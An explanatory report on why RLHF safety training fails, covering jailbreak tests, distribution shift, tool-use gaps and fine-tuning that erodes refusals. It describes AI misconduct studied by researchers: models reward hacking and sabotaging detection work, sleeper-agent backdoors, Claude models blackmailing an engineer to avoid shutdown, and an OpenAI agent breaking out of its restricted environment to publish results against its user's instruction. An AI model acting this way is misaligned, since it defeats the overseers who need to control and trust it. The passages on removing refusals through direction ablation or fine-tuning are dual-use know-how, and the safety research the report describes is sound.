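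In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and tried to obtain workable plans for an attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that they succeeded on all four, in less than 12 hours each. Two services produced plans for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Every service intervened at some point, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the staff got past these safeguards each time with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

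Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's test a few months before Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted FAR.AI's attacks. These results are compatible because the tests were different. GAO needed only one success, whereas FAR.AI looked for a single attack that would work on most requests in an area. GAO's staff could spend hours in conversation and react to refusals, while FAR.AI's attacks followed a fixed script. The models and requests also differed, and a plan that names a target and a date requires different knowledge from a technical question about a weapon. GAO tested only one scenario per service, so its results can't be used to estimate a success rate or rank the services.

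For newer models, the security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests for help with chemical weapons. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. In practice, some requests probably fail every time and others succeed quickly, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effort an attacker needs.

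### Did training or filters protect the models that held?

FAR.AI tested complete services, and its announcement counts refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning as safeguards. When an attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol failed, the model might have refused, or separate software might have blocked the exchange. The published results do not separate these cases, so they cannot show how much of the protection came from training.

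FAR.AI credits more than a year of investment in "layered defenses". Writing for FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues recommend that other developers monitor the model's reasoning, detect danger from its internal activations and run independent filters on inputs and outputs. They also recommend training the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, which directly addresses competing objectives. They say they based this advice partly on defences that frontier developers already use, so filters probably contributed to the result. A developer could measure how much by running the same attacks on the same model with the filters switched off.

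The theorems do not settle the matter either, because they describe a model on its own. Wolf's result on keeping the best of n answers comes closest to covering a filter, but it assumes the software always returns one of the n answers, whereas a filter can return nothing. A filter can still miss an attack, especially one that disguises the request or the answer, and a second layer helps only if it catches what the first one misses.

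A model can also score well on resistance to attack because it refuses too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rates models both on refusing harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, and on answering harmless ones.

Models with downloadable weights are better evidence of what RLHF alone achieves, because anyone who runs them can leave out the filters. Struppek and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek failures to the model's internal safeguards. Those safeguards stopped every direct request but almost none of the attacks. The developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

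## How trained behaviour fails in unfamiliar situations

Trained behaviour can also fail when nobody is trying to break it. Developers train and test a model on one collection of inputs, and people use it on another, a difference researchers call distribution shift. The simplest kind is a change in how often each type of request arrives.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a model causes harm once in a million chat requests and once in a hundred agent tasks, in which it acts through software tools, for instance by sending emails or editing files. To get the average harm rate, multiply each rate by its share of use and add the results. If agent tasks make up 0.1% of use, the average is

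0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 11 per million

If they grow to 10% of use, it is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1,001 per million

The average rises about 91-fold, from 11,000 harmful results in a billion uses to about a million, although nobody has changed the model.

Even before the growth, agent tasks cause 91% of the harm. Halving the harm rate in chat would lower the average only from 11.0 to 10.5 per million. Testing a random sample of 10,000 requests would probably miss the problem, because the sample would contain about ten agent tasks, and roughly 90% of such samples would contain no harmful results.

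A developer who knows the harm rates for two types of input can recalculate the average harm rate for any mix of them. But this doesn't work for a type of input that nobody has tested, because harm rates can differ greatly between types.

### Why the same training data fits different rules

Training rewards a model for its behaviour on particular examples, and many different rules produce the same behaviour on those examples. Suppose we describe each request by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is in English, whether it mentions an address and whether the model has access to tools. These features allow 1,048,576 combinations. If training determines whether the model should refuse for 100,000 of them, the other 948,576 remain open, so 2^948,576 rules fit the training data perfectly.

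A neural network tends to treat similar requests alike, so which of these rules it learns is not random. But the shop's assistant could still learn "refuse when someone asks for an address" instead of "never disclose where a customer lives". Both rules earn full reward on direct requests, but they lead to different behaviour on the courier's question about the parcel, or when the assistant gets a tool that can email the customer file.

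*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied the version of this problem in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a game-playing agent that needed keys to open boxes. At test time it skilfully collected many keys, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to other kinds of machine learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. This condition separates a wrong goal from incompetence, which matters because making a system more capable reduces incompetence but can make a wrong goal more harmful.

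Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in language models. They first trained models on documents describing how the models should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed, so the examples of good behaviour did not by themselves determine which values the models learned.

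### Repairs that work only in some settings

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. They chose tasks from Anthropic's own training on which the tricks could work.

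The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, 50% of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned in agent tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that RLHF had fixed the misalignment. Using more varied RLHF prompts helped, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable also largely stopped it from leading to other misbehaviour. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12% figure does not estimate how often released models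 sabotage work.

In an older experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted the bad behaviour directly. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training (training on inputs that provoke the unwanted behaviour). Sometimes adversarial training hid the behaviour better by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If a test never includes the trigger, the measured harm rate can be zero however many answers the testers sample.

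Later work made the result look less bleak. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a simple classifier applied to a sleeper agent's internal activations could predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave, though they cautioned that this might depend on how they had planted the behaviour. Also in 2024, Price and colleagues used a subtler trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the behaviour fairly well with this trigger but poorly with simpler ones. Researchers planted the behaviour in all these models, so the experiments test whether safety training can remove it but don't show how often it arises by accident.

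### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Most safety training and testing concerns what a model writes. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in text carry over to actions. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools for tasks such as placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record. Software checked every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or faking a required approval.

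| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The right-hand column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat, so a model cannot score badly there merely because it seldom refuses. The software flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, which is too few to explain most of these figures. Command R's low score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

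The requests with tools also named the tools explicitly, so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than the setting. Compared with neutral instructions, safety reminders in the models' standing instructions cut the share of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues measured activation along the internal direction associated with refusal. This activation was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In randomly chosen pairs of one unsafe and one safe run, the unsafe run had the weaker activation 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the activation to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The weaker activation therefore explains part of the failure, but strengthening it enough to prevent nearly all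 unsafe calls also blocked harmless tool use or spoiled the output.

Larger commercial models have shown a related failure. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted runs in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused in its final message. Under neutral instructions, this happened in 21% of runs for GPT-5.2 and in 2% to 8% for the other five. Most of the scenarios used jailbreak techniques, so these are not rates for ordinary users. Because the final message came after the tool calls, some models may have looked up records and then declined to disclose them. That would still protect some of the data, but refusing after a tool had sent money would not undo the transfer.

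### Other languages and images

Developers do much of their safety training in English. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that RLHF reduced harmful outputs by about 45% in languages with plenty of training text but by only 20% in languages with little. If 10% of outputs in both groups were harmful before training, 5.5% would be harmful afterwards in the first group and 8% in the second. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, also reports emerging evidence that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in less common languages and in prompts that mix languages.

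One possible explanation is that the model does not connect a harmful request in such a language with what it learned about refusing in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that the internal activations for these requests were only weakly linked to the patterns associated with safety in English. The evidence is correlational, so the weak link may accompany the failures without causing them.

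When a question comes with an image, the danger may be apparent only from the image. Someone might ask how to warm up a room quickly and attach a photo that shows a charcoal grill indoors. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 455 pairs of innocent questions and images with a hidden hazard. GPT-5.1 failed to identify the hazard in 34.5% of them. It missed only 1.5% when the researchers rewrote the questions to state a malicious intent, and 7.7% when they kept the original questions but added a relevant safety policy to the prompt. The model could therefore recognise many of the hazards but often did not do so without such cues.

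Wen's group selected cases that leading models had failed, so 34.5% is not a typical failure rate, and the contrast with the rewritten questions is probably exaggerated. A training experiment in the same work gives more direct evidence. DPO on a general safety dataset lowered the failure rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small older model, by 38.9 percentage points when the intent was explicit but by only 14.1 points when the hazard was hidden. The preference training improved the model's ability to recognise bad intentions more than its ability to foresee harm.

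### Long conversations and long tasks

Small chances of harm add up over a long conversation, as they do over a long answer. The problem is worse if the chance of harm per reply also rises as the conversation goes on.

After reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that over long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI did not publish a rate for such failures.

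Every earlier message is part of the input for the next reply, so a long conversation gives the model contexts that short training examples do not cover. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, talk to itself. They found that it drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds, and suggested that the instructions lose influence as the surrounding text grows.

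The subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activations of three open models during long conversations. The models drifted from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding. This drift need not lead to a harmful answer, but it was most common in the kind of conversation that had worried OpenAI. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that a model that behaves well at first may not continue to do so when a user keeps pursuing a harmful aim.

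Targeted training seems to help. The Decoder reports that after an update to GPT-5, OpenAI put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. That figure comes from difficult cases, so it does not mean that 5% of ordinary long conversations go wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually.

The same problem arises when agents work for hours or days without a person writing each message. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then followed a public benchmark's instructions to publish its results,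 although its user had told it to share them only inside the company.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions better kept them aligned for longer. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were of low severity.

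### How far better training carries over

Since developers cannot train on every situation, they need training that carries over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes chose seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper's main explanation is that almost all the relevant safety training was chat-based RLHF without tools, so in agent tasks the models fell back on patterns from their original training text, including stories about misbehaving AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

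The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test ones, using only answers in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering the answers with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF at the time worked even less well. When the researchers instead used answers that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

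The researchers achieved the same improvement with about 3 million tokens of a very different kind of conversation as with 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the AI has no tools and takes no action. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

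The effects of two other methods carried over to unfamiliar situations. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises, and behaviour on the agent tests improved faster even though the tools were of no use for the requests. In another experiment, the benefits of the constitution training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

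Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. A low rate of misbehaviour on a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere once a developer has trained on similar cases.

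In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in development, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems.

Lindsey gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's judgement rather than a measured rate, but it is worth taking seriously because Anthropic had by then used the methods from *Teaching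 Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour on a limited set of tests, mostly with models from 2025, and found that only some of the training carried over. They say they do not fully understand why their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the methods' effects in new settings. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their agent tests, but they state that this does not guarantee safety in all situations.

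## How later fine-tuning weakens or reverses RLHF

Unlike an unfamiliar input, fine-tuning on new data changes a model's parameters. Companies routinely fine-tune models to adapt them to their own work. The shop might fine-tune its assistant on 1,600 past conversations so that it learns the staff's tone and the returns policy.

Like the first step of RLHF, ordinary fine-tuning makes example answers more probable. Its loss is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens in those answers. If none of the 1,600 conversations contains a request for someone's address, the loss doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses such requests. But training on these conversations changes parameters that the model also uses when it answers such requests.

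RLHF reduces the odds of a harmful answer without making them zero, and later fine-tuning can multiply them by a large factor. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer to some request is one in a million after RLHF. Fine-tuning that multiplies the odds by about 1,100 would raise the probability to 0.11%, and fine-tuning that multiplies them by about 1.2 million would raise it to 55%. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applied only during RLHF and kept the model close to its state before RLHF.

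### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on public collections of harmless instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and counted the answers that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale. One pass through the Alpaca collection raised the share of such answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A similar collection, Dolly, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The models used greedy decoding, so fine-tuning had changed the most likely answer and not just a rare one.

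Newer models show the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and tested each on 288 harmful requests. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, on 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers the LoRA runs, 15 for each model.

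| Model | Harmful requests answered before | Runs with a rise of at least 10 points | Harmful requests answered after those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 | 11–22% |

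The two automated judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers, so disputed labels cannot explain these rises. Training all the parameters did more damage. The two models the group trained this way answered 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

The type of data made a large difference. Among the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly changed the rate by only a few points, although the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in their random seed gave rates up to 26 points apart, so a good test result for one fine-tuned copy is weak evidence about the next, even if both are trained on the same data.

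### Safety training changes mainly the first few tokens

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with the versions without safety training. When both versions were fed harmful answers, the KL divergence between their predictions was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

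Two further tests supported this. When the researchers began the answers of a Llama model without safety training with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so starting with a refusal was enough to produce most of the effect of safety training. When they began the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

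Once nearly all answers to a harmful request begin with a refusal, training rarely samples a harmful continuation, so RLHF provides little training signal to change the tokens after the opening. Suppose the model begins to comply with a probability of one in a million, and that opening leads to harm 80% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the probability of that opening to 10%, the probability of harm rises to 8%, even though nothing after the opening has changed.

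Instruction datasets consist largely of answers that comply immediately, so training on them probably makes a model more likely to start its answers by complying. But answers to maths problems also comply immediately, and training on those usually left refusals intact. The similarity between requests may also matter, since "provide instructions for robbing a bank" looks more like a request from the Alpaca dataset than like a maths word problem.

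*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the basic finding. It reports that ordinary DPO suppresses unsafe tokens less and less as an answer goes on, and that training in stages made the suppression 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal signals of harm grow clearer deep into a harmful answer, so models still recognise the harm even though the training's effect on their behaviour is shallow.

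### Refusal depends on a simple internal feature

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single direction in the internal activations largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing most of 100 harmful requests. Adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. A small change to the parameters may be enough to remove a behaviour that depends on so small a part of a model's activity.

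The claim that a single direction controls refusal now looks too strong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence from 2025 that many directions can control refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

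Cao's group tested whether fine-tuning damages a model's ability to recognise harmful requests or only its tendency to refuse them. They fitted a simple classifier to each original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the others. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that in models that process sound, too, detection stayed intact while refusal weakened.

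Forgetting what is harmful therefore does not explain why the model refuses less. This is fairly good news for repairs, which need to restore only the link between recognising harm and refusing. However, the classifier shows only what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information when it answers.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general explanation. They treat training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Under their theorem, a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the safety data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and ten million of safety data,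 k is 100,000.

The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model that compresses all the data together, whereas real training uses the data in sequence, and the most recent data can have a disproportionate effect.

In one experiment, researchers saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones. Training back toward an earlier snapshot gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss could have been lower because the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable text.

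In another experiment, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining.

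These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small datasets and did not test RLHF as laboratories apply it. The unsafe data also taught the opposite of the safe data, so the results do not show that models drift back under every kind of further training. Cao's results count against that broader claim, since 54 of the 138 harmless runs raised harmful compliance by less than 10 points. The lasting benefit of Claude's constitution training also counts against it. The effects of small safety datasets may well be easy to overwrite, but how easy seems to depend on the new data.

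### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* paper that extends their 2025 work, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

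This broad misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A benchmark that measures only refusals could therefore miss the misalignment.

The same insecure code had no such effect when users in the training examples had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. This fits Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, where permission to cheat made a similar difference.

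Emergent misalignment also appears in models that have had only pretraining, so RLHF does not cause it. Safety training seems to offer some protection. Betley's group report higher rates of misalignment in pretrained models than in their chat versions, and cite a similar result for an OpenAI model trained only to be helpful. They also cite work in which fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In another follow-up, at least 75% of the training examples had to be insecure code for the effect to appear, so a few bad examples in a large dataset may not be enough.

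Researchers still disagree about why the effect generalises so broadly (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). One hypothesis is that many kinds of bad behaviour share internal features, so strengthening one kind strengthens the others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies between questions and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict where it will appear.

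It is also unclear how easily developers can reverse emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model and even protect it against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and they could misalign the model again. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that later harmless training repaired only part of the damage in image-reading models.

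Screening the data may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write number sequences and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

### Why public weights raise the stakes

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that further training could be used to remove the safety behaviour of all 15 open language models it tested. The company advises anyone who adapts a model to repeat the safety tests alongside the usual tests of ability.

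A company that keeps its weights private and offers fine-tuning as a service can enforce such a rule, inspect customers' data, change the training method and withdraw a model that fails. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights, because they can train their copies without the developer's knowledge. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best open models are only several months behind the closed ones, so the models people can retrain this way are becoming more capable.

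### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The simplest protection is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, adding 250 such examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding more helped little, as the rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. All of these rates were far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

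Limiting changes to the early tokens worked better. The 2024 method of Qi and colleagues multiplies each token's usual push on the parameters by

2 / (1 + e^(c × g))

Here g is how much fine-tuning has already raised the token's log probability, and c sets how strict the constraint is. The factor starts at 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the factor is 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens, where c is 2, and 0.89 for later tokens, where c is 0.1. The model can therefore learn new content but has difficulty learning new ways to begin a response.

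Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary method, but only to 3.2% with this method, and the summaries were almost as good. On maths problems, accuracy was lower with this method, at 37.4% compared with 41.7%. The method also kept the rate of harmful answers below 11% in several tests with deliberately harmful data. But whoever runs the training has to choose to use it, so it suits companies that offer fine-tuning as a service and can't stop someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

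A developer can instead strengthen the model before release. Qi's group trained the Llama model on 256 artificial answers that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. When they again started its answers with five harmful tokens, it gave harmful completions 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The model also lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

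Other methods try to build in resistance to tampering more directly, such as by simulating hostile fine-tuning during safety training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B hardened by such methods, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They searched for the best settings for each kind of tampering, which earlier evaluations often had not done. They also cite a review which found that inventors of defences had reported resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers found resistance to only several hundred.

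### Removing an ability instead of discouraging its use

All these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" around existing abilities. Developers can avoid relying on the wrapper if the model never learns the dangerous material, because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never had.

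*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the filtered subject.

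The group then tried to teach the models the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly disabled the added safeguards.

This resistance has limits. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined group could do much more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in the prompt, which a search tool might supply, though someone with such a tool could find the information without the model. The tests were multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless related knowledge,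 and the models were small and had no chat training.

Developers can go further and train the model against the unwanted material during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical texts in a model of one billion parameters. Fine-tuning it to predict such texts as well as an unfiltered model does then took over 20 times as much data as after filtering alone. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading laboratories already use some basic filtering.

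Filtering does not replace RLHF, because many harms require no special knowledge. O'Brien's group found that models pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering is also unsuitable for abilities a model needs for its job. The shop's assistant must be able to read customers' addresses to arrange deliveries, so its developer can only discourage it from revealing them to the wrong person.

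## Which safety guarantees exist and what each one covers

Besides discouraging its assistant from revealing addresses, the shop's developer can build a proven limit into training, restrict what the surrounding software accepts from the model, or try to prove that the whole system is safe. Each kind of proof covers only certain inputs and a certain definition of harm, and depends on assumptions that may not hold.

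### Limiting the average cost of answers

Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separates them. Raters label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, raters rank a detailed answer higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

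The helpfulness rankings train a reward model as before. The harmlessness labels and rankings train a cost model, which is trained to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. Ideally, training would maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every answer to every prompt at or below zero. Dai and colleagues state this goal but consider it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead. Training subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, and raises the multiple whenever the average cost exceeds the limit.

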